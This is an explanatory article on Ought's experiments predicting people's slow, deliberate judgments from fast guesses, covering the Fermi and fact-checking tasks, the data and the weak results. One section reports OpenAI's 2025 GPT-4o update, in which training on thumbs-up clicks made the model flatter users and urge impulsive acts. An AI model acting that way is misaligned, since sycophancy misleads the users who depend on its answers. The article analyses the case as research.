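# Ought's experiments on predicting slow human judgments from fast ones

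## What did Ought and its partners set out to do, and why?

Predicting Slow Judgments was a machine-learning project that Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, ran with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2017 and 2018. They wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict what a person would conclude after long thought if it learned mostly from quick guesses by that person and others. In the main study, more than 800 people estimated the probability that numerical comparisons and statements by American politicians were true, first within seconds and then again with minutes to think. The researchers trained models to predict the later answers, but the models did little better than simple baselines. The researchers judged their dataset a poor test of the question, and Ought turned to other work.

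One of the political statements came from Mitt Romney. In a May 2012 interview, while running for president, he said that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government: "we actually cut it." In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a talk about the project, Evans gave an example of how a judge named Alice might estimate the probability that this claim is true. After 20 seconds she has no idea and answers 50%. Her answer falls to 40% at one minute and 20% at 320 seconds, then rises to 25% at nine minutes. Given days to look into it, she answers 0%. A second judge, Bob, starts at 55%, moves to 70% and stays there. Evans presented these figures as a guiding example, not as results.

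Jacobson (2012), in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, checked the claim for PolitiFact, the fact-checking site whose verdicts the study used. State spending rose about 24%, from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002, the last budget before Romney had any influence, to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007. After inflation, spending fell by about 0.3%, but as a share of income earned in the state it rose by 0.13 percentage points. Jacobson used raw dollars because Romney had not qualified his claim, and rated it False. The check required budget figures from two organisations and interviews with six people. Someone else could do the same work and still give the claim a 20% chance of being true, because the verdict depends on the choice of measure. It also depends on the wording. FHI's website description of the study had Romney claiming to have cut the *rate of growth*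 in government, a weaker claim that Jacobson's figures do not settle.

### Fast and slow, and how to score them

The project's technical report, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), defines a fast judgment as one that takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. A slow judgment may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with others.

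In the experiments, "fast" and "slow" have narrower meanings. A time budget is the most time a participant may use before the website records an answer. The fast judgment is a participant's answer under the shortest budget, which in the main study was 15 seconds for the Fermi task (is one quantity smaller than another?) and 30 seconds for the Politifact task (is this political statement true?). The slow judgment is the same participant's answer to the same question after the longest budget, which ended a little over four minutes into a Fermi question and eight minutes into a Politifact question. Participants could answer sooner, so a "slow" judgment might have taken only half a minute. The project was motivated by judgments that take hours or days, such as the five days of deliberation Evans imagined for Alice, but its data cover judgments that take minutes.

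The distinction Evans and colleagues draw between fast and slow judgments resembles Daniel Kahneman's in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is effortful and analytical. They acknowledge the likeness but sort judgments by how long they take and whether the person drew on outside information. They leave open what kind of thinking was involved, since a quick judgment can also rest on analysis. For example, someone who multiplies two rough figures within ten seconds has used System 2 to make a fast judgment, while someone who looks at Romney's sentence for eight minutes can still keep their original hunch. Sorting by time is also more practical, because the researchers could time a judgment but collected no data that could show which system produced it.

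The researchers called the answer they treated as correct the ground truth. For Fermi it was a computed value, for Politifact the verdict of the professional fact-checkers. In the main study the algorithms did not have to predict it. Their target was what one particular participant would come to think, right or wrong. Evans took up the obvious question of why one would not simply predict the truth, and gave two answers. The judgments he ultimately cared about depend on people's preferences, which are neither true nor false. And the fact-checkers' labels are expert judgments too, some of them mistaken. (The pilot study of 2017 did use the ground truth as its target, on the view that it was the most thorough judgment to be had.)

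The main study scored both its participants and its algorithms by squared error, whereas the pilot had scored its algorithms by accuracy, the share of cases they got right. Squared error is the square of the difference between a probability and its target, averaged over all cases; lower is better. For participants, the target is the truth. If a statement is false, its target is 0, so an answer of 20% scores 0.04, 50% scores 0.25, and 90% scores 0.81. For algorithms, the target is the participant's slow judgment. If a participant ends at 25% on the statement about Romney and Massachusetts, an algorithm that predicts 0% has an error of 0.0625, even though the statement is false.

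Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. On ThinkAgain, the main study's website, Ought told volunteers that being calibrated means the things you judge 90% likely happen roughly 90% of the time. If half the statements in a set are true, a person can be perfectly calibrated by always answering 50%, without distinguishing true from false. Under squared error, where lower is better, that person scores 0.25, and anyone who can tell true from false, with suitable confidence, scores lower.

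### People, money and dates

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to find ways for machine learning to help people deliberate. Owain Evans was his counterpart at FHI. Chris Cundy, Zac Kenton and Tom McGrath of Oxford are co-authors of the technical report, as are Ryan Carey and Andrew Schreiber. The report gives Carey's and Schreiber's affiliation as Ought, but an Ought update from the same week counted Carey among the collaborators at FHI. Neal Jean and Girish Sastry did important early work.

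The report acknowledges one source of funding, grant 2015-144846 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. This is almost certainly the $227,212 grant described in the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, with Evans as primary investigator. Evans (2020) lists it in his CV as a joint grant with Stuhlmüller for 2015 to 2018. The grant came from the programme described in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Elon Musk backed the programme, which planned to support teams for up to three years.

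In the application, Evans had proposed something rather different. He wanted to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from their choices, without the usual assumption that people choose well. People procrastinate, act on impulse and plan worse routes than Google Maps does, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. Slow judgments can be read as another way around this problem, because they involve asking people directly and giving them time to answer.

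Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, also recommended $525,000 to Ought for general support, mostly for hiring, rather than specifically for this project. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, made a separate grant of his own.

For the pilot study in 2017, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to answer 500 questions per task. Evans (2017) presented the pilot in *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* on 9 December at *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop that Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues organised at the machine-learning conference NIPS. For the main study, the team used volunteers on ThinkAgain, which FHI advertised as a set of games with feedback on the player's calibration. The technical report on the main study is dated 13 July 2018.

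Three days later, Ought (2018) announced in a progress update that it would hold off on further work. In its last update of the year, Ought (2018) described six months of research on factored cognition, which means answering a hard question by splitting it into small pieces for people who do not see the whole question. Evans and Stuhlmüller had a separate grant from the Future of Life Institute for this research from 2018 to 2021.

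### The case for predicting slow judgments

The argument starts from what people want automated. A patient wants the advice a doctor would give after a thorough examination, and a company wants to know which engineers it would hire at the end of a long series of interviews. Evans and colleagues work through the case of a student who is writing a thesis on recent Chinese history and looks for video lectures. The most useful recommendation would reflect the opinion of another student who had tracked down the lecturer's sources. The recommendation she gets may well reflect whether viewers clicked on the video and pressed Like. (They use YouTube as the setting and add that they mean no comment on its actual algorithm.)

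Careful opinions of this sort are scarce because they take so long to produce. Evans and colleagues suppose that finding the errors in one lecture takes five hours of fact-checking. Ought's web page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the same figure for a single label, meaning one answered example for an algorithm to learn from. At that rate a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. In five hours, a person could instead make 600 guesses of 30 seconds each. The gap is even wider on the big platforms, where quick signals take essentially no extra work because people click, share and comment anyway.

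So developers train on the signals they have, and up to a point this serves everyone. A viewer knows within seconds if a lecture is inaudible or off the subject, and a careful student would agree. Evans claimed in 2017 that a system trained on easily collected signals may at first do well by the standard of slow judgments too, but "will ultimately diverge" from them. For example, a crude lecture recommender could improve at first by dropping the recordings with no sound, which would please both kinds of viewer. Once those were gone, the lectures with many Likes would differ from the rest in things like polish and the speaker's confidence. Further training on Likes would then select for these qualities, which a lecture full of errors can also have.

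Evans and colleagues consider the objection that YouTube and Facebook may be entertainment businesses, for which a quick reaction is a good measure. They answer that people also go to such sites to learn something or to prepare a business decision, and then want what they would rate highly after a careful look. That seems right, though it leaves open how often people use these sites that way.

The divergence was a premise of the project that the experiments could not have tested, because they recorded only how far people's fast and slow answers agreed on a fixed set of questions. The divergence should appear when a system is trained to produce statements that look true to someone judging them for 30 seconds, and nobody trained such a system.

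### A later case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something closer to such a test happened in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI gives a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late in training, a model writes responses, a mixture of reward signals scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.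 In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI admitted more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

A thumbs-up is a clear example of a fast judgment. In deciding whether to release the update, OpenAI also had to weigh quick opinions against more considered ones. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts, who spend a lot of time with each new model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' opinion and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

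The case also fits the first half of Evans's claim, since OpenAI still regards the clicks as often useful: a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It is weaker evidence about causes. The same update changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part." Its account includes no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. The uneasy experts worried more about tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. Still, the case documents an instance in which training put more weight on a quick signal and the result pleased people in brief trials but failed on a longer look. This shows that the danger is real, but a single case can't establish how common it is.

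OpenAI's first remedy was to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This signal is slower than a click, but it still isn't a deliberate judgment, and a person can be satisfied for months with someone who flatters them.

### What the researchers hoped to build

Evans proposed that a system optimize for the predicted slow judgment and use quick guesses, advertising revenue or a stock price only as evidence of what that judgment would be. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, made the clicks part of the reward. Researchers would collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and an algorithm would learn how the fast judgments relate to the slow ones. For example, Alice's guess after 20 seconds is evidence of what she will think later, and Bob's guess may be too.

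For this to work, fast judgments must carry some information. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project's code repository, the team limits its interest to questions whose true answer takes a long or expensive process to find, but for which a quick guess is still useful. Evans and colleagues expected many questions to be like that. They compare human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is interrupted and gives better answers the longer it runs. They note exceptions, such as a long calculation, where a person who is halfway through may have no idea of the result. Where the comparison holds, a fixed budget might be better spent on a mixture of fast and slow judgments than on slow ones alone.

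In 2017, Evans set the research goal of making training for slow judgments *competitive* with training for cheap signals on practical tasks, such as those of Apple's voice assistant Siri. He meant that the finished system should run at a similar speed, learn from a training set of similar size, and not take, for example, twenty times as long to train. This goal is demanding, but he needed it because cheap signals require no expensive data collection and suit standard methods. Developers would have to care a great deal about having better-considered labels to give up both advantages.

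Part of the plan did not fit this goal well. The questions were so hard that Evans did not expect an algorithm to predict Alice's verdict from the text of a question alone, so he also gave it her quick guess about that question, in use as well as in training. An assistant that must wait 20 seconds for a human guess before it can act is much slower than one that doesn't have to wait. The problem is smaller when the quick signal is a click that people make anyway, but someone still has to see the item first. Evans listed prediction without such guesses among his future directions.

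Evans and colleagues also wanted algorithms that "know what they know", which give confident predictions where they have learned a pattern and well-calibrated, uncertain ones everywhere else. They did not expect high accuracy, because they considered both tasks, in their general form, to be AI-complete, meaning that solving them would take something like the full range of human intelligence. In one of Evans's examples, Alice puts the statement that Obama will enforce Sharia law at 0% from the first 20 seconds to the end, so an algorithm could reasonably be confident about her verdict. On Romney's budgets, its prediction should stay near the middle, and a system built around the algorithm could then hand the question to a person.

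Ought wanted this behaviour to survive distribution shift, which occurs when a system is given cases unlike those it was trained on. On this view, a trustworthy system must detect when a situation is unfamiliar and do something cautious, such as asking a human for guidance, but it does not have to find the best action. The main study did not test this, because its test cases were a random sample of the same data as its training cases, and the same people and questions could appear in both.

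The project drew on two of Paul Christiano's ideas about how to keep capable AI systems in line with what people want. The first is an approval-directed agent, which at each step chooses the action it expects a human overseer would rate highest after thinking it over at length. No overseer can spend five days on every action, so the agent has to predict the slow judgment. If it predicted only the overseer's first reaction, it would inherit the faults of that reaction. The second idea, distillation, is training a fast model to imitate the results of a slower process. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a neural network learns to predict what a long search through possible moves would find. The search then uses the improved network to find better moves, and the cycle repeats. Christiano's scheme replaces the search with human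 deliberation, aided more and more by machines. Evans and colleagues thought that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could exceed human abilities and still be interpretable to people. Ought treated its project as a simplified test domain for the distillation step, because in the first rounds, when the person thinking has little help, distilling their judgment is much the same task as predicting what they will conclude.

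## What were people asked to judge, and how long did they have?

To test whether quick guesses help to predict considered judgments, the researchers needed both kinds of answer from the same person to the same question. Evans and colleagues found no suitable existing dataset. Many record judgments that people presumably took time over, including film reviews, referees' scores for academic papers and verdicts from London's Old Bailey court. But a referee's score, for example, comes without the referee's first impression or a record of how long the referee spent on the paper. The closest was a study of doctored images that mislead people, which recorded judgments under different time limits, but even its slower judgments were fairly quick, and the task was not AI-complete.

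The team designed its own tasks to meet four requirements. In its general form, a task had to be AI-complete, so that no algorithm of the day could work out the answers. A quick guess had to carry some information about the slow judgment, but not so much that there was nothing left to predict. Further thought or evidence had to improve people's judgments. Finally, there had to be a ground truth, so that the researchers could check whether people did better with more time. This last requirement was mainly a convenience, since many of the judgments that motivated the project have no right answer.

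They also hoped that participants would differ, with some stronger on science and others on sport, and that some questions would be much harder than others, so that an algorithm predicting individuals would have differences to use.

### The Fermi task

The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for estimating quantities from rough assumptions. Participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. Some questions involve a single quantity, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg (adults commonly weigh twice that). Others combine several. One example in Evans's talk was whether the production budget of *The Force Awakens* in millions of dollars, minus the value in cents of three dimes and two pennies, minus the top speed of a horsefly, is below 1,343. It is, because no film has cost close to 1.3 billion dollars and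 the subtractions only make the total smaller. A participant who notices this can answer within seconds, without estimating the horsefly's speed.

Other questions need the extra time. One from the main study is whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. Suppose Alice, the imaginary judge from Evans's talk, gets this question.

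She has 15 seconds for her fast judgment. That is barely enough to read the question, so she answers 50%.

The website then gives her another 60 seconds to change her answer if she wants. She starts with the coins. $600 is 2,400 quarters, and if each weighs a quarter of an ounce, they weigh 600 ounces, or 37.5 pounds. She rounds this to 40 and divides 328 million by it. She now has to decide whether Canada covers less than 8.2 million square miles. She isn't sure, but 8.2 million sounds like a lot, so she moves to 65%, which is her medium judgment.

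She spends the last period, 180 seconds, estimating Canada's area. She remembers that Canada is a little larger than the United States, which she pictures as 3,000 miles across and perhaps 1,200 from north to south, or 3.6 million square miles. Even if she is wrong by a factor of two, Canada's area is under the limit, so her slow judgment is 95%.

Alice is right. According to the U.S. Mint's *Coin Specifications*, a quarter weighs 5.67 grams, so the coins weigh almost exactly 30 pounds. Canada covers about 3.86 million square miles. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 116 million, little more than a third of the limit. Alice's figure for the coins was 25% too high, but her squared error still falls from 0.25 to 0.1225 and then to 0.0025.

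This example is well suited to longer thought because it can be broken into parts that most people know something about. Another question from the talk was whether a bushpig weighs less than 99 kg, and five minutes of thought doesn't help much with that if someone has no idea how big a bushpig is.

A Python script generated the questions and computed the answers, which makes the claim about AI-completeness weaker for this dataset than for the task in general. For the general task, Evans and colleagues have in mind something like a job interview for high-achieving undergraduates, where every question is new. The script's questions all had the same form, and at least one of them (is the drive from London to Amsterdam shorter than 371 miles?) appears among the examples for both the pilot and the main study.

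### The Politifact task

For the other task, the team downloaded statements by American politicians and journalists from PolitiFact, together with the fact-checkers' verdicts. Participants saw each statement with some details about it, gave a probability that it was true, and could do research online. In the pilot they used a restricted version of Google's search engine. Evans does not explain the restriction, but it may have been meant to keep participants from finding PolitiFact's published verdicts.

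One of the statements comes from Rob Portman's 2010 Senate campaign, when he said that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed in February 2009. Koff (2010), in *Portman uses new and improved job-loss number to criticize stimulus*, rated this True because official figures through August 2010 showed 149,200 fewer jobs than when the package passed. The date matters, since PolitiFact had rated Portman's June claim of 150,000 lost jobs Half True because the count then available was 127,900. A participant in the experiment, at least seven years after the campaign, had a few minutes to find the employment figures for 2010 rather than current ones.

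A claim by Mark Zaccaria, a candidate for Congress in Rhode Island, was less clear-cut. He said that his opponent, James Langevin, had voted to spend "$3 billion for a jet engine no one wants." Emery (2010) found in *Zaccaria says Langevin voted to spend "$3 billion for a jet engine"* that Langevin had voted for the engine. But the bill provided $485 million for it, about a sixth of what Zaccaria claimed, and a majority of the House wanted it. Emery rated the statement Barely True, a rating that PolitiFact renamed Mostly False in July 2011.

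PolitiFact's ratings are thus graded, while the experiment treated each statement as either true or false. Evans and colleagues do not explain how they sorted the ratings in between. The sorting makes no difference for a plain verdict, such as the False rating that Sherman (2014), in *Republican Party attacks Charlie Crist for Digital Domain mess*, gave the party's claim that Crist was embroiled in a fraud case over a "de facto Ponzi scheme". It does matter for Zaccaria's claim, because a participant who learns that the vote happened but the price was wrong might reasonably answer 40%, which has a squared error of 0.16 if the statement counts as false and 0.36 if it counts as true. In the main study, the sorting affects the scores of the participants and of two comparison models that had access to the ground truth, but not those of the other algorithms.

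### One question, several answers

In both studies, each participant answered the same question over several consecutive time periods, while a progress bar showed the time remaining. In each new period, the participant could keep or revise their previous answer. An answer given in the first few seconds and never revised therefore counted as both the participant's fast judgment and their slow one.

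This design gave the team fast and slow judgments from the same person on the same question, which the older datasets lacked. It may also have pulled those judgments closer together, because people tend to stay near a number they have already given. The team could have avoided this by giving some people 15 seconds and others four minutes, but then no one would have given both a fast and a slow judgment. The design may also have pushed the judgments apart, because someone who knows that more time is coming may enter 50% as a placeholder instead of the hunch they would have reported if their first answer were final.

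### The pilot study

For the pilot, the team recruited 250 workers per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened out people who failed a standard reasoning test. The workers' average age was 35, and about half reported having at least a bachelor's degree. Each task had 500 questions, half with the answer "true" and half "false". On the Fermi task, workers had a scratchpad for their calculations.

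Each worker answered every question four times. The time budgets, counted from the start of the question, were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for Politifact, which had longer ones to leave room for research. (Evans also describes each period as three times as long as the one before it. That does not fit: cumulative budgets of 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds imply periods of 20, 40, 120 and 360.)

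Workers received base pay whatever they answered, plus a bonus that depended on their squared error. Everyone began with ten questions, and those who had got at least 70% right could go on to another ten, and so on. The people who contributed most to the data were therefore better judges than the average worker, or luckier. Someone guessing at random on ten true-or-false questions has about a one-in-six chance of getting seven or more right.

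The workers answered an average of 24 Fermi questions or 14 political ones, and the full dataset has 37,562 responses. These figures are consistent, since 250 people answering 24 questions and 250 answering 14, with four responses to each question, would give 38,000. The figures on a later slide in the same talk fit less well. Evans puts the Politifact data alone at about 20,000 judgments from about 150 people, with about 11 judgments per question. The other figures are 250 people, 7 participants per question and an implied total of about 14,000 judgments. Evans may have mixed up the two tasks, since 11 is the number given elsewhere for Fermi, but that would not explain the 150 people.

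### Why the team gave up on paid workers

Evans and colleagues could not find a payment scheme for Mechanical Turk that brought out honest effort. They worried that workers would answer 50% to everything or look up the answers to Fermi questions.

The scoring rule makes it hard to prevent both low effort and cheating. A worker who answers 50% to everything makes no effort and has a squared error of 0.25. Suppose that several minutes of thought would bring the same worker to a well-calibrated 75%. The expected error would then be 0.1875, an improvement of 0.0625. Looking up the weight of a blue whale takes a few seconds and reduces the error to zero, which is four times the improvement. A small bonus therefore gives workers little reason to think, and a large one gives them an even stronger reason to cheat. On the Politifact task, only low effort is a problem, because research is part of the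 task.

Evans and colleagues do not report how many workers did either of these things. Cheating would have biased the pilot's Fermi data as well as adding noise. Workers could look up little in five seconds but had plenty of time to do so in 320, so the slow judgments would have looked better than thought alone could have made them.

### The main study

For the main study, the team turned to volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and recruited them through social media. FHI told them that they did not need to sign up. On the ThinkAgain website, which it has since discontinued, Ought offered players feedback that would also show whether they improved with practice. Players could choose Fermi problems or political fact-checking. (Machine-learning researchers could also choose to rate papers in their field.)

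This largely removes the motive to cheat, since volunteers who look up the answers spoil their own feedback. But volunteers can leave at any time. The median participant answered five questions on each task, compared with eleven Fermi questions and ten political ones in the pilot, where the first batch alone had ten questions. People who seek out calibration practice also probably think about probabilities more carefully than most.

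The team cut the number of answers per question from four to three and gave people longer for the first. The periods lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds on the Fermi task and 30, 90 and 360 seconds on the Politifact task. Participants chose their probability from 20 options.

The table compares the two studies. All time budgets run from the start of a question. The number of people per question in the main study is calculated from the totals that Evans and colleagues report.

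| | Pilot study | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid workers, 250 per task | Volunteers, 619 for Fermi and 594 for Politifact |
| Reward | Base pay, and a bonus based on squared error | Feedback on accuracy and calibration |
| Fermi time budgets | 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds | 15, 75 and 255 seconds |
| Politifact time budgets | 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds | 30, 120 and 480 seconds |
| Fermi questions | 500 | 2,379 |
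| Political statements | 500 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 37,562 in all | 18,577 for Fermi and 7,974 for Politifact |
| People per Fermi question | 11 | 2.6 |
| People per political statement | 7 | 1.5 |

### How much data was there?

Evans and colleagues round the total to 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. The counts for the two tasks add up to 26,551 judgments and 1,213 participants, so up to about 400 people could have done both tasks.

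The average number of questions per person also doesn't match the totals. The technical report gives averages of 12.9 for Fermi and 6.4 for Politifact. At three judgments per question, however, 18,577 judgments from 619 people come to 10.0 questions each for Fermi, and 7,974 from 594 people come to 4.5 for Politifact. Perhaps the averages leave out people who answered very few questions. Evans and colleagues dropped such people from one of their analyses, but they don't mention doing so here. Ought's guide to the project's public repository doesn't explain the averages either, but it lists where to find the answers for each task, and a recount from those files could resolve the discrepancy. The totals are probably more reliable, since they agree with the rounded number in the report's summary.

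The data are thin even in total. Only a third of the judgments are slow, about 6,190 for Fermi and 2,660 for Politifact, or 2.6 per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement. Counting each person's set of answers to a question once, the main study collected slightly fewer sets than the pilot (about 8,850 against 9,390) and spread them over four times as many questions. Having more questions gave an algorithm more evidence about what makes a question hard, but fewer people's answers to compare on each one.

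In a grid of the Fermi data with a row for each person and a column for each question, about 5% of the cells contained answers in the pilot and about 0.4% in the main study. The shortage of judgments was worse for the political statements. If they averaged 1.5 judges each and every statement had at least one, then about half or more had exactly one. For those statements, an algorithm predicting what one person would conclude had no one else's guesses to use.

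## Did people judge better when they had more time?

The plan depended on people judging better when they have longer to think. Otherwise, there is little to gain from predicting their slow judgments instead of their fast ones. In the pilot study, people with more time picked the right side more often, but they also grew more confident, and they were overconfident about the political statements. In the main study, participants' slow judgments scored only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

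### The pilot study

On the Fermi task, accuracy rose from 59% at five seconds to 79% at 320 seconds, the most time allowed. On Politifact, it rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at nine minutes. Evans compared these figures with base rates of 51% and 52%, roughly the accuracy of giving the same answer every time. So even the first guesses were slightly informative, as the team had hoped, and more time seemed to help a lot on Fermi.

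The typical participant may have done worse than this. Evans labels the figures "mean of quickest judgment" and "mean of slowest judgment", so he may have averaged everyone's answers to each question and then checked which side of 50% the average fell on. Such averages are usually more accurate than individual guesses, because people's errors partly cancel out. If so, 79% is the accuracy of a group of about 11 people. Some of the gain on Fermi may also have come from workers who looked up the answers.

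Squared error, which takes confidence into account, was less encouraging. It tended to fall with time on Fermi but rise on Politifact. Evans also sorted the participants into five equal groups by accuracy. On Fermi, squared error fell only for the more accurate participants, and in his summary he reports a clear improvement only for the top fifth. On Politifact, even the top fifth stopped improving after about 200 seconds. He does not mention sorting people on one set of answers and scoring them on another, as the team did in the main study. If he used the same answers for both, the top fifth includes some people who were just lucky, which makes the group's results look better than they should.

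Confidence changed more than anything else. On Fermi, most first answers were 50%, and most final answers were 0% or 100%. But people seldom changed their minds, which Evans defined as going from below 50% in one period to above it in the next, or the reverse. On Politifact, this happened in 12% of cases in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The figures for Fermi were 13%, 13% and 6%.

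The fourth period was by far the longest, with three quarters of the total time on Fermi, but people made the fewest changes in it. One reason is that most people took much less time than they had. The count of changes also leaves out anyone who moved from exactly 50% to one side. Most workers began at 50% on Fermi, so such moves probably account for much of the gain in accuracy.

### How more right answers can go with a worse score

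It may seem odd that accuracy and squared error could both rise on Politifact. Suppose someone picks the right side in a share *a* of cases and always states the same confidence *c* in the side they pick. Their squared error is (1 − *c*)² when they are right and *c*² when they are wrong, so the average is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)².

The first term on the right depends only on how often the person is right, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The second is a penalty for poor calibration. The table applies the formula to the pilot's accuracy figures, using made-up confidence levels.

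| Share of answers on the right side | Stated confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 0.246 |
| 65% | 65% | 0.228 |
| 65% | 80% | 0.250 |
| 65% | 90% | 0.290 |
| 79% | 79% | 0.166 |
| 79% | 100% | 0.210 |

A person who is right 56% of the time and states 56% confidence has a mean squared error of 0.246. If nine minutes of research raise their accuracy to 65% but their confidence to 90%, their error rises to 0.290, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

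The break-even point is a confidence of 2*a* − 0.5. For someone who is right 65% of the time, that is 80%, and any greater confidence scores worse than a constant 50%. For someone who is right 75% of the time, it is 100%, so they can be certain about every answer and still score no worse than a constant 50%. This may be why the results differed between the two tasks. People became much more confident on both, but accuracy passed 75% on Fermi and stopped at 65% on Politifact. It would also explain why squared error on Fermi fell only for the more accurate participants, if the others' accuracy stayed too low for near-certainty to score better than a constant 50%. The formula is only approximate because people are more confident on some questions than on others.

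### The main study

Evans and colleagues found the same movement away from 50% in the main study. Fast judgments were often exactly 50%, and with more time people became confident in one direction or the other. People who started out confident were less likely to change their answer. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but the differences were "not as large as we had hoped".

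The technical report charts the improvement but doesn't give an average error for either fast or slow judgments. The average for slow judgments can, however, be derived from the algorithms' results. One comparison model, Clairvoyant, has access to the correct answers and predicts that every participant will give them with complete certainty. If a statement is false and a participant's final judgment is 30%, Clairvoyant's prediction of 0% has a squared error of 0.09. The participant's own squared error is the same, because it is the squared distance between the same two numbers. Clairvoyant's average error is therefore the participants' average squared error on the slow judgments in the test set, which was a random sample of the data. It is 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact. Evans and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from how they define the model.

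Always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25. Participants' error was 0.034 lower than that when they had up to four minutes per Fermi question, and 0.008 lower when they had up to eight minutes per political statement and could search the web. If their fast judgments were at least as accurate as always answering 50%, the extra time could have reduced their error by at most these small amounts.

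The scores were so poor partly because participants were confident but often wrong. Another simple model, which always predicts 50%, had an average error of 0.138 on Fermi and 0.137 on Politifact. This error measures how far the slow judgments lay from 50%, and it is as large as if everyone had answered either 13% or 87%.

The two errors together also give the average probability that participants assigned to the correct answer. Let *x* be the distance of a judgment from 50%, positive if the judgment is on the correct side and negative if it is on the wrong side. The squared error is then (0.5 − *x*)², or 0.25 − *x* + *x*². On Fermi, the squared error averages 0.216 and *x*² averages 0.138, so *x* averages 0.25 + 0.138 − 0.216 = 0.172. On Politifact, the same calculation gives 0.145. Participants therefore gave the correct answer an average probability of about 67% on Fermi and 64.5% on Politifact.

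So people did know something, but they lost most of the benefit by overstating it. If each Politifact answer's distance from 50% is multiplied by *k*, the average error becomes 0.25 − 0.145*k* + 0.137*k*², which is lowest when *k* is about 0.53. Moving every answer about halfway towards 50% in this way, so that 95% became 74%, would have reduced the error from 0.242 to 0.212. On Fermi, the best adjustment is smaller (95% becomes 78%) and reduces the error from 0.216 to 0.196. The participants were volunteers who had come to practise calibration, although most answered too few questions to get much feedback.

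Either mild overconfidence in everyone or a minority who clicked on 0% or 100% without much thought could have produced these averages. The error also varied between questions. On many, most people were confidently right and the average error was near zero, but on others it was above 0.25, which means that people tended to be confident and wrong. On Politifact, some of the error may also come from how the team sorted PolitiFact's middling ratings into true and false.

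### Was this to be expected?

Psychologists often use a design much like Ought's, in which people answer a question quickly and then answer it again after reflection. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used it in four experiments with roughly 100 people each. In one kind of problem, experimenters draw one person at random from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers and reveal only that the person is strong. This suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer far more likely. In the other kind, people have to say whether a conclusion follows from two premises, even if the conclusion is hard to believe.

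Participants first gave the answer that came to mind, and could then take as long as they liked over a second answer. To stop them from thinking through the first answer, Bago and De Neys imposed a three-second deadline in one experiment, made people hold a pattern of dots in memory in another, and did both in a third. In the remaining experiment, they relied on instructions alone.

Thinking again made people's answers only slightly more accurate. On problems like the one about the boxers, where intuition points to the wrong answer, people went from wrong to right in 10% of cases and from right to wrong in 3%, a net gain of seven percentage points. On the logical problems with a misleading conclusion, the figures were 6% and 4%, a net gain of about two points. Of the final answers that were correct, 75% on the first kind of problem and 88% on the second had been correct from the start. People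 who kept their first answer had been very confident in it at the outset, whether or not it was right, while those who changed it had been less sure.

Much of this matches the Ought data, in which people also rarely switched sides and confident first answers tended not to change. The team could have predicted this, since Bago and De Neys note that studies from 2011 and 2012 had already found that people mostly stick to their first response. But the pilot's 20-point gain on Fermi is much larger than any gain in these experiments, probably because the problems were of a different type. Many people can see within three seconds that 995 engineers outnumber 5 boxers, but hardly anyone can multiply the weight of a pile of coins by the area of Canada in five seconds. Most Fermi participants began at 50%, so they had no first answer to stick to.

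De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed research on logical, moral and cooperative decisions and concluded that reflection rarely replaces a wrong first answer with a better one. In one large online experiment cited in the review, people solving classic reasoning problems got 59% right when they worked at their own pace, 52% when told to give the first answer that came to mind, and 62% when told to reflect deeply. Hurrying people therefore lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, while telling them to reflect raised it by 3.

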